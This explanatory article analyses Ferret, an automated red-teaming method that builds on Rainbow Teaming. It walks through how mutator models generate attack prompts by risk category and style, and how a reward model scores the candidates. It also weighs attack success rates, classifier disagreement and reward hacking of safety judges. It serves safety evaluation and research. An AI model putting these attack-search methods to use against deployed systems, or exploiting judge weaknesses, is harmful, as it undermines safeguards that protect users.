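# Ferret: reward-model scoring for faster automated red teaming

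## What is Ferret, and what was it meant to improve?

Ferret is a method for automatically finding prompts that make a large language model give unsafe answers. It extends Rainbow Teaming, a search method that Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) at Meta, University College London and Oxford introduced in a paper of the same name. In each round, Ferret picks a gap in its collection of attacks, writes several candidate prompts for it, discards those on the wrong subject and keeps the one that a scoring model ranks as most harmful. Tej Deep Pala, Vernon Toh, Rishabh Bhardwaj and Soujanya Poria, at Nanyang Technological University and the Singapore University of Technology and Design, posted *Ferret* online in August 2024. The published version (Pala, Toh and colleagues, 2025) appeared in November 2025 in the Findings of EMNLP, a companion volume to a natural language processing conference.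 *FERRET*, by Mehrabi, Albiero and colleagues (2026), describes a different method from Meta that attacks models through whole conversations of text and images.

### Automated red teaming and the need for variety

Red teaming means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it behave unsafely. Human testers write adversarial prompts, which are meant to draw unsafe answers, and read the responses. This is slow and expensive, and a team can miss whole areas of weakness. In automated red teaming, one language model writes the prompts, the target (the model under attack) answers them, and another model judges whether the answers are unsafe. Mehrabi and colleagues still see a use for both methods, because people cover a wide range of topics, including new ones, and automation makes it possible to test at scale.

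A high success rate can mislead a tester. If a program returns a hundred working prompts that all reword a single role-play trick, the developer has learned of only one weakness, and a model retrained on those prompts may learn to resist little else. Samvelyan and colleagues therefore wanted varied attacks, both to leave fewer gaps in the diagnosis and to provide broader training data. Their method filters out any new prompt too similar to the one it came from. When they switched the filter off, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but self-BLEU, a measure of how much the prompts' wording overlaps, also rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because the search was reusing its best prompts throughout the collection.

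Earlier automated methods often produced attacks with little variety. Some relied on one fixed attack strategy. Others, such as PAIR and Tree of Attacks with Pruning, had a language model refine a prompt repeatedly, but a person first had to specify each harmful behavior, so human effort grew with the number of prompts. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly describes earlier methods as usually achieving either diversity or effectiveness, but rarely both.

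### MAP-Elites

Quality-diversity algorithms look for many effective solutions at once that differ from one another in ways the user has chosen. Rainbow Teaming builds on a simple algorithm of this kind, MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) described in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. In one of their examples, MAP-Elites returns the fastest robot it can find for each combination of height and weight, such as tall and light, whereas an ordinary optimizer returns only the fastest robot it can find overall.

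The user supplies a performance measure f(x), here the speed of design x, and a feature function b(x), here its height and weight. Dividing each feature into intervals produces a grid of cells. For each cell z, the algorithm looks for the design with the highest f(x) among those whose features b(x) fall in z.

The algorithm begins with a batch of random designs and puts each one in the cell that matches its features, keeping the better design when two land in the same cell. It then repeatedly picks a filled cell at random, copies the design there, alters the copy, and measures the copy's performance and features. If the cell matching those features is empty or holds a worse design, the copy goes in; otherwise the algorithm discards it. The process stops when time runs out or the grid is full enough.

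A copy often belongs in a different cell from its parent, which gives the method much of its strength. A search for one best design can get stuck on a mediocre one when every small change makes it worse. In MAP-Elites, a design that is ordinary in its own cell may be one alteration away from an excellent design in another. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment from the same year in which MAP-Elites found better solutions in each cell than separate searches for each cell did. Their own paper was a preliminary draft, and they warned that its data might change.

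### How Rainbow Teaming works

Rainbow Teaming applies this scheme to prompts. In the safety experiments of Samvelyan and colleagues, the grid, which they call the archive, has 10 risk categories along one side (fraud and scams or self-harm, for example) and 10 attack styles along the other (such as role play, misspellings or appeals to authority). Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. Language models take over the work of altering and comparing. One iteration runs as follows:

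1. The program picks a parent prompt at random from the archive and, separately, a destination cell for the new prompt. It favors destinations with a low fitness score, which is the probability of "unsafe" according to Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier.
2. The mutator, a language model, rewrites the parent twice, once to fit the destination's risk category and once to fit its attack style.
3. The similarity filter drops the new prompt if it is too close to its parent. This removed about 24% of the candidates.
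4. The target answers the new prompt.
5. The judge, another language model, compares that answer with the answer to the prompt already in the destination cell. It votes several times, with the two answers in both orders, because language models can favor a position. If the new answer wins as the more harmful one, the new prompt takes the cell.

MAP-Elites measures a new solution to find its cell. Rainbow Teaming differs in two ways that matter for Ferret: it chooses the cell first, and it relies on the mutator to write a prompt that fits. Samvelyan and colleagues had good reasons for this: a classifier can put prompts in the wrong cell, and a mutator without an assigned cell might miss entire categories. But no step in the loop rejects a prompt in the fraud row that has nothing to do with fraud.

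The other difference is that the program updates the archive using the judge's comparison instead of a numerical score. Language models agree with people more often when they compare two answers than when they grade one, and a score with a maximum gives no further guidance once a prompt reaches it. To test the choice, the team ran a version that replaced prompts based only on Llama Guard's score. Its success rate rose when Llama Guard did the evaluation and fell when GPT-4 did. They took this as a sign of reward hacking, in which a search exploits the quirks of its scorer without getting better at the real task. Ferret's preferred version goes back to a score, which comes from a reward model trained on ranked pairs to rate harmfulness, so this result is a reason to check Ferret's output with an evaluator that wasn't used in the search.

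### What Rainbow Teaming achieved in 2024

The main targets were small open models from 2023 and 2024. After 2,000 iterations against Llama 2-chat 7B, a Meta model with seven billion parameters, Samvelyan and colleagues had archives with an attack success rate (ASR) of about 92%. ASR is the share of prompts in the archive whose answers a classifier, here GPT-4, labels unsafe. The rate was about the same for Llama 3-Instruct 8B and reached 98% for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These are averages over three runs. The mutator and the judge were both versions of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters.

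The method did worse when it wrote every prompt from scratch, and also when it altered prompts only within their own cell. This supports the argument from MAP-Elites that prompts in one cell are useful starting points for prompts in another.

The classifiers were decent but imprecise substitutes for human readers. Four of the authors labeled 100 answers by hand and agreed with one another 83% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with them 81% of the time and Llama Guard 78%, so a gap of a few points between two methods means little by itself. The headline figure applies to a model with no system prompt, the standing instructions a developer puts before a conversation. With an older system prompt that stressed safety, the ASR as judged by GPT-4 was 51%, although that prompt also made the model refuse some harmless questions.

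The prompts were also meant to help make models safer. The team generated 15 archives against Llama 2-chat 7B, totaling 1,500 prompts, and set three archives aside for testing. Llama 2-chat 70B wrote safe refusals to the other 1,200 prompts, and the team fine-tuned the 7B model on these prompts and refusals. On the 300 held-out prompts, the attack success rate, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 92% to 0.3%. Scores on two general benchmarks fell only slightly, from 22.4% to 21.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 41.2% to 40.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

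The held-out prompts came from the same process as the training prompts, so 0.3% overstates the model's robustness. When the team ran Rainbow Teaming again on the fine-tuned model, it reached an ASR of 39%. This is still well below 92%, and it better indicates how the model would fare against an attacker who adapts. Fine-tuning also helped against PAIR, a different attack method, whose success rate on a separate set of harmful requests fell from 14% to zero. Samvelyan's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, reports that Rainbow Teaming helped Meta evaluate and improve the safety of the Llama 3 models.

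Pala and colleagues suggest that Ferret's prompts could help make larger models safer, but they did not train a model on the prompts to test this, so their evidence concerns only attacks.

### The weaknesses Ferret was meant to fix

Pala and colleagues criticized Rainbow Teaming for converging slowly, depending on a large mutator that outsiders could not get, and producing prompts that can drift out of their assigned categories.

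The original method was slow. Each iteration took two calls to the mutator, one to the target and four to the judge, or 14,000 calls over a full run, and each call processed a whole batch of prompts. Samvelyan and colleagues used a cluster with between 128 and 256 A100 graphics processors available to them, and a typical run took about two days, which they acknowledged was substantial. More than half of the calls went to the judge, and *RainbowPlus* (2025), a later extension of the method, criticizes the judge's pairwise comparisons as computationally inefficient.

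Pala and colleagues describe Meta's mutator as an in-house Llama 2 70B model that was not publicly available. They instead used Mistral 7B, an open model a tenth of the size. Meta's team had also withheld its mutation prompts to prevent misuse, so outsiders had to write their own. Pala and colleagues could not precisely reproduce the original results, which they attribute mainly to the different mutator.

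Drift happens when the mutator does not distinguish the categories well. When asked for a prompt about fraud, it may produce one about hacking. The target's answer may well be unsafe, and if the judge ranks it above the old one, the prompt goes into the fraud row. The archive then looks full even though the target's weaknesses on fraud have not been tested. A larger mutator, or one trained specifically on the categories, should make this mistake less often.

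The first and third complaints therefore depend partly on the second. Pala and colleagues say that convergence is slow especially without a large, fine-tuned mutator. Meta's own runs show little sign of serious drift. Llama Guard counted an attack as successful only if the answer violated the assigned category, and the ASR it measured against Llama 2-chat 7B was still 95%. Ferret looks to me more like a way to make Rainbow Teaming work with models that a university group could obtain and afford than a repair of the method as Meta ran it.

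### Ruby Teaming

*Ruby Teaming* (Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2024), posted in June of that year by three of Ferret's four authors, had already tried another remedy: adding a memory to the archive. Rainbow Teaming discards a prompt as soon as a better one takes its cell, but Ruby Teaming keeps the last three successful prompts for each cell, with a short written critique of how well each one drew out the intended kind of harm. The mutator receives these notes when it adapts a new prompt to the cell's attack style. Mistral 7B served as mutator, judge and critic.

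Ruby Teaming reached an ASR of 74% against Llama 2-chat 7B, compared with 54% for the group's own version of Rainbow Teaming. The classifier was Llama Guard 2, the successor to Llama Guard, and it also counted only violations of the assigned category. Ruby Teaming raised the rate from 30% to 90% for privacy and from zero to 70% for specialized advice (such as medical or legal advice), but the rate stayed at 40% for violent crimes and at zero for child sexual exploitation. A longer memory did not help, since after 1,000 iterations the ASR was 65% with a memory of three prompts and 49% with a memory of four.

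The 54% is at least as informative as the 74% because it comes from the same target that Meta's team had attacked with a success rate above 90%. Toh and colleagues also attribute their failure to match the original results mainly to the smaller mutator. However, the two experiments used different risk categories and classifier versions, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to the mutator's size. Ferret kept the small mutator and reused Ruby Teaming's instructions for the mutator and judge, but left out the memory.

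## How does Ferret generate, score and keep prompts?

Ferret keeps Rainbow Teaming's archive and its cycle of rewriting and replacing prompts, but it generates five new prompts instead of one each time it visits a cell.

Pala and colleagues used an archive with 110 cells, one for each combination of 10 attack styles and 11 risk categories. The attack styles come from Rainbow Teaming. The risk categories are the 11 that Llama Guard 2 supports from a 13-category taxonomy by MLCommons, an AI benchmarking consortium. The program first fills the archive with random prompts from Anthropic Harmless, a public dataset, then runs for 2,000 iterations with a batch size of 10. If a batch means the same as in Rainbow Teaming, where the program handles many parent prompts at once, a full run makes 20,000 visits to cells and can produce 100,000 candidates.

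### Choosing a cell

As in Rainbow Teaming, the program favors destination cells with a low fitness score, which now comes from Llama Guard 2. The chance of picking a cell whose current prompt has a fitness of z is:

P(cell) = exp((1 − z)/T) / (sum of exp((1 − z′)/T) over all cells)

The temperature T controls how strongly the program favors weak cells. Pala and colleagues set it to 0.1, as Meta's team had. At that temperature, a cell with a fitness of 0.2 has a weight of e^8 and a cell with a fitness of 0.9 has a weight of e^1. The weaker cell is therefore e^7, or about 1,100, times as likely to be chosen. At a temperature of 1, it would be only twice as likely.

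If 109 cells score 0.9 and one scores 0.2, the formula sends about 91% of visits to the low-scoring cell. This focuses effort where attacks are failing, but a few cells where the target keeps resisting can take up much of a run. Once every cell scores close to 1, the formula chooses among them almost uniformly.

### Writing and filtering candidates

The mutator, Mistral 7B, writes five versions of the parent prompt to fit the destination's risk category, then rewrites each one in the destination's attack style. It works from a short definition of the risk category, which gives a small model less guidance than the examples Meta's mutator used, including a handcrafted set for each attack style.

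A similarity filter then drops any candidate that scores above 0.6 against its parent on BLEU, a measure from 0 to 1 of how many short word sequences two texts share. Meta's team used the same threshold. The filter doesn't compare the five candidates with one another or with other prompts in the archive, so near-copies of those can still get in.

The target then answers every remaining candidate. That can mean five answers where Rainbow Teaming needs one.

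After that, the category filter discards candidates that Llama Guard 2 does not place in the intended risk category. Pala and colleagues describe this step as sorting the prompts, but they instruct the classifier to assess the target's answer, which explains why the filter runs so late. They also give it the verdict "unsafe" in advance and have it name only the category, so even a refusal may receive a category and pass. The filter checks whether a candidate is on the right subject, and the scorer judges how harmful it is.

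Ferret has no similar check on attack style. A prompt in the misspellings column could be spelled perfectly and still stay there, so the archive's variety in attack style is less well supported than its variety along the grid's other dimension.

Finally, a scoring function ranks the surviving candidates, and the best one replaces the cell's current prompt only if it scores as more harmful. All four scoring functions in the paper measure only harm, and diversity comes from the grid and the filters, although Pala and colleagues say that their ranking takes both into account.

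All this adds model calls to each visit. Rainbow Teaming makes seven model calls for each new prompt. Ferret with a reward model needs up to 25: ten rewrites, five answers, five category checks and five scores. It saves time only if better selection reduces the number of visits enough to make up for the extra calls.

If each candidate had an independent 10% chance of beating the current prompt, the chance that at least one of five would beat it is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. That is about four times the chance of a single candidate, for five times the writing, and real candidates are not independent because they share a parent. The rest of the gain has to come from picking the strongest of several winners and from graphics processors handling the five in parallel. When Pala and colleagues varied the number of mutations from one to five, the success rate rose faster with three or more, but three, four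 and five all leveled off at around 94%. Three might have worked nearly as well as five with less computation.

According to its code repository, Ferret needs at least four A40 graphics processors, which is still a small fraction of what Meta's team had.

### The four scorers

Pala and colleagues tried four ways of picking the winning candidate. The last column shows how many comparisons Mistral 7B must make as judge when all five candidates pass the filters.

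| Scorer | How it picks the winner | Comparisons by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 fitness | The candidate with the highest probability of "unsafe" wins if it beats the current prompt | None |
| Judge | Mistral removes candidates that lose to the current prompt, then runs a knockout among the others | Up to 9 |
| Judge plus fitness | Mistral removes candidates that lose to the current prompt, then the highest fitness score wins | 5 |
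| Reward model | The candidate with the highest reward-model score wins if it beats the current prompt | None |

At Meta's rate of four calls per comparison, nine comparisons would take 36 calls for a single cell. Ferret's judge also has a narrower task than Meta's. It picks the worse violation within the assigned risk category rather than the more harmful answer in general, which should reduce drift slightly.

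The advantage of scoring prompts over comparing them in pairs grows with the number of prompts. *RainbowPlus*, which stores many prompts in each cell, argues formally that comparing M candidates with m stored prompts takes up to M × m comparisons, while scoring the candidates takes only M evaluations. Ferret stores one prompt per cell, so its saving is smaller.

Llama Guard 2 fitness is the simplest scorer and the most exposed to the reward hacking that Meta's team found, because the search targets whatever Llama Guard 2 classifies as unsafe and the same model then measures the attack success rate. The reward model was meant to provide an equally convenient score without using the same classifier.

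### Training the reward model

To collect training data for the reward model, Pala and colleagues ran the Rainbow Teaming pipeline with five mutations per iteration. In each iteration, they used the Mistral judge and Llama Guard to rank the five new prompts and the cell's existing prompt from most to least harmful. They do not explain how they combined the two models' outputs into one ranking.

Their example has five mutations, m1 to m5, and an existing prompt, e1. Suppose the ranking is m2, m4, m1, e1, m5, m3. Each prompt forms a pair with its neighbor, and the first member of the pair is the preferred one:

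(m2, m4), (m4, m1), (m1, e1), (e1, m5), (m5, m3)

One ranking of six prompts thus gives five pairs. The full dataset had 24,000 pairs, the equivalent of 4,800 complete rankings.

Pala and colleagues do not print the loss function, the quantity that training tries to make small. The standard one for this task is:

loss = −log σ(r(w) − r(l))

Here r(w) is the score of the preferred text, r(l) is the score of the other text, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the difference into a probability that the preferred text is the more harmful one. When the scores are equal, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred text leads by 2 points, the probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13, so training changes the model most on pairs it ranks in the wrong order. Pala and colleagues trained with LLaMA-Factory, an open-source toolkit, and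 a copy of the toolkit's code on Hugging Face computes this loss.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave it unchanged. Both prompts in each training pair also come from the same cell, so a score of 3 for a fraud prompt need not be comparable with a score of 3 for a hate-speech prompt. This is not a problem for Ferret because it uses the reward model only to compare prompts for the same cell. It still relies on Llama Guard 2's fitness scores to choose between cells.

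Using only neighboring pairs from each ranking is unusual. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, used every pair, which would be 15 pairs for six items. A model that gets all five neighboring pairs right must also get the other ten right, so in principle nothing is lost by omitting them. But neighboring pairs are the hardest to label. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the quality gap between the two chatbots widened. Ferret's dataset leaves out the easy comparisons, such as best against worst, where a judge's label is most trustworthy.

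The smaller set of pairs may help limit overfitting. The InstructGPT team found that shuffling all the pairs into one dataset made the reward model overfit after a single pass, because the same answers appeared in different pairs, so they processed all the pairs from one ranking together. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book, also warns that comparisons sharing a prompt are highly correlated. Ferret reduces the repetition by using each prompt in at most two pairs from a ranking, although training went through the whole dataset three times.

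Pala and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They used a learning rate of 0.00005 and cut texts off at 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). They set aside 10% of the pairs for validation but reported no accuracy on them, so it is unclear how well the reward model reproduces even the labels in its own dataset.

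They also tried smaller base models. As judged by Llama Guard 2, Ferret's peak success rate was 84% with Qwen 1.5 0.5B, 90% with Gemma 2B, 89% with phi-2 and 95% with Llama 3 8B. These models come from four families, so size may not explain the whole difference.

### Scores and comparisons

Samvelyan and colleagues objected to using a score to decide which prompts stay in the archive, because of reward hacking and because a score can reach its maximum. If two prompts both have a probability of 1.0, the scores don't show which one draws the worse answer.

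The team also ran a version without the judge against Llama 2-chat 7B. That version soon pushed Llama Guard's score to its maximum and then made few further changes, while the version with the judge kept replacing prompts even after it had filled the archive with successful ones. When the team read the prompts, they found those from the version without the judge to be of lower quality.

Llama Guard rated the version without the judge as more successful, but GPT-4 rated it as less successful, which is good evidence of reward hacking. The continued replacements are weaker evidence of progress, because a judge that has to pick a winner will keep replacing prompts even when the two answers are equally harmful. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this tendency to pick a winner by giving four language models pairs of answers that followed formatting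 instructions equally well but differed in style. The models declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases when they compared the answers directly, but gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of cases when they scored each one separately.

Meta's experiment also changed two things at once, replacing comparisons with scores and replacing a general language model of 70 billion parameters with a safety classifier. The result is strong evidence against using Llama Guard's probability alone, but weaker evidence about scores in general.

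The evidence that comparisons agree better with human judgments is also modest. Samvelyan and colleagues cite Zheng and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 matched human experts 66% of the time when it compared two answers and 60% when it graded them singly. With ties left out, both figures were 85%. Comparisons mainly helped to separate answers that grading had scored equally. They also introduced a bias from the order of the answers. When the researchers swapped two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases.

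Comparisons can be gamed too. Tripathi and colleagues made the losing answer in each pair more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This flipped about 35% of the direct comparisons but only 9% of the preferences based on separate scores. They studied the quality of ordinary answers, not harmfulness, so the figures may not carry over to red teaming. Still, the results cast doubt on the assumption that comparisons are safer in a search that rewards prompts for exploiting scoring mistakes.

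The score from Ferret's reward model has no upper limit, so it can in principle still separate prompts that Llama Guard would all score 1.0. The model also scores candidates one at a time, so it can't favor whichever comes first. Its scores always produce a consistent order, whereas a judge comparing pairs can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

Ferret's search could still exploit errors in the reward model. The training pairs contain no human labels, so the reward model learned to imitate the Mistral judge and Llama Guard, including any errors they make consistently. If the judge tends to mistake a dramatic tone for harmful content, the reward model will probably learn to do the same. The search then looks for the highest scores among tens of thousands of candidates, and some of those scores will be high because the reward model is wrong. The InstructGPT team added a penalty to limit this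 kind of over-optimization, even though their reward model was trained on human rankings. Ferret has no such penalty, though its filters rule out some prompts that might exploit the reward model.

The reward-model version of Ferret still uses Llama Guard 2 to choose which cells to visit and to filter candidates by category, and Llama Guard helped rank the training pairs. A high success rate according to Llama Guard 2 is therefore partly a result of the method's design. GPT-4 has no role in the search, so its judgments are a better test of whether the reward model learned to recognize harm.

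## Does Ferret find more successful attacks, and find them faster?

Pala and colleagues report that Ferret with its reward model reached an attack success rate of 95%, "46% higher" than Rainbow Teaming, and cut the time needed to reach 90% by 15.2%. The 46% is a gain in percentage points over a plain version of Rainbow Teaming that scored 49%, so Ferret nearly doubled the number of successful prompts. But the time saving is measured against a stronger version that already had Ferret's category filter.

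The 95% success rate is for attacks on Llama 2-chat 7B. Llama Guard 2 scored the attacks, counting one as successful only if the answer was harmful and violated the assigned risk category.

### How much the category filter contributes

Both baselines use Mistral 7B as mutator and judge, start from the same prompts as Ferret, and generate one candidate per visit. They differ from each other only in the filter. Each risk category has ten prompts in the archive, so the published rates convert exactly into counts.

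Against Llama 2-chat 7B, 54 of the plain baseline's 110 prompts succeeded. Adding the filter raised this to 98, and Ferret with the reward model reached 105. The filter therefore accounts for 44 of the 51 extra successes, and the five candidates and the reward model together account for the other seven. Against Llama 3-Instruct 8B, the counts were 66, 101 and 103, so the filter accounts for 35 of the 37 extra successes.

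Pala and colleagues deserve credit for the filter, but it is the easiest part of Ferret to copy. Anyone running Rainbow Teaming could add it without generating five candidates or training a reward model.

These counts also favor the filter, because Llama Guard 2 serves as both the filter and the judge. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* describes using automated graders in both roles as common in the field and warns that it risks reward hacking.

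Ferret's simplest scorer ranks candidates by their Llama Guard 2 fitness. Llama Guard 2 scored the resulting archives at 100% against both targets, while GPT-4 scored the same archives at 78% and 76%. Pala and colleagues interpret the difference as possible overfitting to Llama Guard 2.

### What GPT-4 found

GPT-4, the outside evaluator, labeled each answer safe or unsafe without checking whether it matched its assigned category. By this measure, the plain baseline already succeeded 92% of the time against Llama 2 and 90% against Llama 3. Ferret with the reward model succeeded 95% of the time against Llama 2, or three more prompts than the baseline, and 89% against Llama 3, or one fewer.

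The plain baseline was thus drawing many unsafe answers, but often on the wrong subject. In the attacks on Llama 2, Llama Guard 2 found no successes in the rows for violent crimes and child sexual exploitation, while GPT-4 labeled 19 of the 20 answers in those rows unsafe. GPT-4 showed no sign of being too quick to call answers unsafe when Samvelyan and colleagues compared evaluators on 100 answers. It labeled 66% of them unsafe, while human annotators labeled 70% and Llama Guard 77%.

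The filter kept prompts on the right subject but somewhat reduced harmfulness. With the filter, the baseline's success rate, measured with GPT-4, fell to 81% against Llama 2 and 80% against Llama 3. Ferret with the reward model also used the filter but recovered most or all of that drop.

A developer wants prompts that pass both tests. Pala and colleagues do not report how many did, but their results by category limit the possible number. If Llama Guard 2 passed eight of a category's ten prompts and GPT-4 passed nine, then seven or eight passed both. Adding up the 11 categories gives the ranges below, assuming that both classifiers saw the same answers. All figures are out of 110.

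| Method | Llama 2: Llama Guard 2 | Llama 2: GPT-4 | Llama 2: both | Llama 3: Llama Guard 2 | Llama 3: GPT-4 | Llama 3: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 54 | 101 | 46–54 | 66 | 99 | 57–64 |
| Rainbow Teaming with filter | 98 | 89 | 77–82 | 101 | 88 | 79–83 |
| Ferret, Llama Guard 2 fitness | 110 | 86 | 86 | 110 | 84 | 84 |
| Ferret, judge | 107 | 83 | 80–83 | 109 | 98 | 97 |
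| Ferret, judge plus fitness | 103 | 100 | 93 | 104 | 88 | 82–86 |
| Ferret, reward model | 105 | 104 | 99–101 | 103 | 98 | 91–96 |

This is better evidence for Ferret than the headline figure. Ferret with the reward model beats the filtered baseline by at least 17 prompts against Llama 2 and at least eight against Llama 3, so the five candidates and the scorer contribute more than Llama Guard 2's counts suggest.

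The evidence that the reward model works better than the judge is mixed. The reward model is at least 16 prompts ahead against Llama 2 but slightly behind against Llama 3. The judge does better on both targets when success is measured by Llama Guard 2 alone.

The classifiers' results differ most for specialized advice. Llama Guard 2 classified all ten of Llama 2's answers to the filtered baseline's attacks as successes, while GPT-4 classified only two that way. The category covers financial, medical and legal advice, so an ordinary answer about taxes could belong in it without being dangerous. GPT-4 received the category's name without a definition. When this category is excluded, Ferret still beats the filtered baseline by GPT-4's classifications, 97 to 87 out of 100 against Llama 2 and 90 to 82 against Llama 3.

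### Is the baseline a fair one?

The plain baseline is much weaker than Meta's version of Rainbow Teaming when Llama Guard judges the attacks. Against Llama 2-chat 7B, the attack success rate was 95% for Meta's version and 49% for the baseline. Pala and colleagues mainly attribute the gap to their smaller mutator. Judged by GPT-4, the rate is 92% in both papers, so the gap is almost entirely in Llama Guard's test, which checks categories. This is consistent with a small mutator writing prompts that stray from their intended category.

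Other differences may have contributed. Pala and colleagues used a newer version of Llama Guard and different risk categories. They also processed ten prompts per iteration, whereas Samvelyan and colleagues list a batch size of 32 for their safety experiments and mention 16 for most of their runs. The reproduced baseline therefore tried fewer prompts than the original over the same 2,000 iterations.

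The 46 points therefore measure an improvement over Rainbow Teaming with a 7B mutator. They do not show that Ferret beats the original Rainbow Teaming, whose published score is also 95%. The paper also does not compare Ferret with Ruby Teaming, although the same group had reported 74% for that method against this target two months earlier.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and the measurements of those quantities must be valid. The paper illustrates the first condition with a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%. The attack that scored 89% counted as successful if the best of 392 answers to a request was harmful, while the other got a single answer. A request with a 1% chance of success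 on each try has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99^392) of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

Ferret's comparison is much fairer than that, since every method ends with one prompt per cell. But over 2,000 iterations, Ferret can try five times as many candidates as either baseline. It would have been useful to also run the filtered baseline for five times as many iterations.

Pala and colleagues also take both the Llama Guard 2 and GPT-4 rates from the archive at the point in each run when Llama Guard 2's rate was highest. Choosing the best of many snapshots raises every method's reported rate, especially if that rate fluctuates, and here it favors Llama Guard 2's figures over GPT-4's. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly note that attack success rates generally rise with the number of options from which the best is chosen.

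Their second condition concerns the classifier's mistakes. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is:

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

TPR is the share of truly harmful answers that the classifier flags, and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it flags. If α is 50%, a classifier with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% flags 60% of answers, while one with a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% flags 46%. Both have an overall accuracy of 80%. Two equally good attacks can therefore get different scores if the classifier makes different mistakes on the answers they draw. This could happen with Ferret, because its variants rely on Llama Guard 2 to different degrees.

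*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four automated safety judges, including Llama Guard 3, against 6,642 human labels. Under attack, the judges were on average only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. Attacks that sampled many candidates also had success rates inflated by false positives. The human labelers saw only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so the result does not measure accuracy on all answers. But Ferret's archive was selected in a similar way, by an automated scorer that picked its prompts from tens of thousands. Pala and colleagues report no human labels that could show how many of the successes are real.

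Ferret also reports no repeated runs or error bars. Samvelyan and colleagues averaged three runs and gave standard errors, which were around one percentage point for their main result. With single runs, a gap of seven prompts, 105 to 98, is weak evidence. If the 110 prompts in each archive were independent, Fisher's exact test gives about a 13% chance of a gap at least that large between two equally good methods. The chance is less than 1% for GPT-4's gap of 104 to 89 on the same target. Both calculations overstate the evidence for a real difference, because prompts in an archive descend from one another and a lucky early discovery can spread to many cells.

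### How much time Ferret saves

Pala and colleagues measured speed by recording the success rate throughout a run and interpolating when it reached set thresholds. The table gives their results in minutes. The Llama Guard 3 figures appear only in the 2024 version of the paper.

| Evaluator | Success rate reached | Rainbow Teaming with filter | Ferret, reward model | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
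| Llama Guard 2 | 75% | 202 | 112 | 44.6% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 80% | 226 | 136 | 39.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 85% | 257 | 234 | 9.2% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 90% | 352 | 299 | 15.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 176 | 73 | 58.3% |
| GPT-4 | 70% | 220 | 156 | 29.1% |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 308 | 221 | 28.2% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | 440 | 416 | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 55% | 176 | 58 | 67.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70% | 421 | 74 | 82.5% |

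Ferret is faster at every threshold, but as judged by Llama Guard 2 and GPT-4, most of its advantage comes early. It reaches 80% an hour and a half before the baseline, but then takes 98 minutes to get from 80% to 85%, while the baseline takes only 31. Ferret therefore helps a user who wants a reasonably good archive quickly much more than one who wants the fullest possible archive.

The paper does not name the target in this experiment. It was probably Llama 3-Instruct 8B, because the filtered baseline peaked at 89% against Llama 2 in the main experiment, so it never reached the 90% threshold. Against Llama 3, the baseline peaked at 101 successful prompts, two more than the 99 needed to reach 90%. The 15.2% saving therefore depends on when two runs found their last few successful prompts, which could easily change if someone repeated them.

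Ferret saves the most time when Llama Guard 3 is the evaluator. Pala and colleagues explain that Ferret quickly reached its highest rate by this measure, while the baseline took much longer. But this result is less favorable to Ferret than it looks. Pala and colleagues set the top threshold according to the weaker method's peak, so at least one of the two methods never reached 75% by Llama Guard 3. And if Ferret's rate by Llama Guard 3 leveled off early, that rate reflected little of the later progress that raised Ferret from below 75% to above 90% by Llama Guard 2. Ferret's rate by GPT-4 did reflect some of that progress, rising from 65% after 73 minutes to 80% after 416. The published version omits the Llama Guard 3 rows without explanation, though its text still mentions that evaluator.

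The reported times almost certainly exclude the time needed to prepare the reward model. The paper does not address this directly, but it measures time over the iterations of the search, and reward-model training is a separate step in the instructions in Ferret's code repository. Producing the training pairs also requires running the five-candidate pipeline beforehand. This preparation happens only once, so a group that runs many searches can spread the time across them. For a single search, it may take longer than the 53 minutes saved.

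Ferret may also send more queries to the target even when it takes less time, because it can send five prompts per iteration where the baseline sends one. Ferret reached the 90% threshold in about 85% of the baseline's time, so each of its iterations would have to take more than four times as long (5 × 0.85 = 4.25) to keep its total queries from exceeding the baseline's. Pala and colleagues do not report query counts. Time is the sensible measure for an open model run on one's own hardware, but with a commercial model that charges by the query or limits the number of queries, Ferret could be faster and still cost more or use more of the quota.

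### Other targets and settings

The published version adds results for three more targets, all scored by Llama Guard. The times are for reaching 85% against Llama 2-chat 13B and 90% against the other two.

| Target | Rainbow Teaming | With filter | Ferret, reward model | Time with filter | Time for Ferret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 13B | 66% | 87% | 94% | 418 min | 234 min |
| Mistral 7B | 63% | 98% | 99% | 44 min | 36 min |
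| Qwen2.5 7B | 59% | 96% | 98% | 110 min | 78 min |

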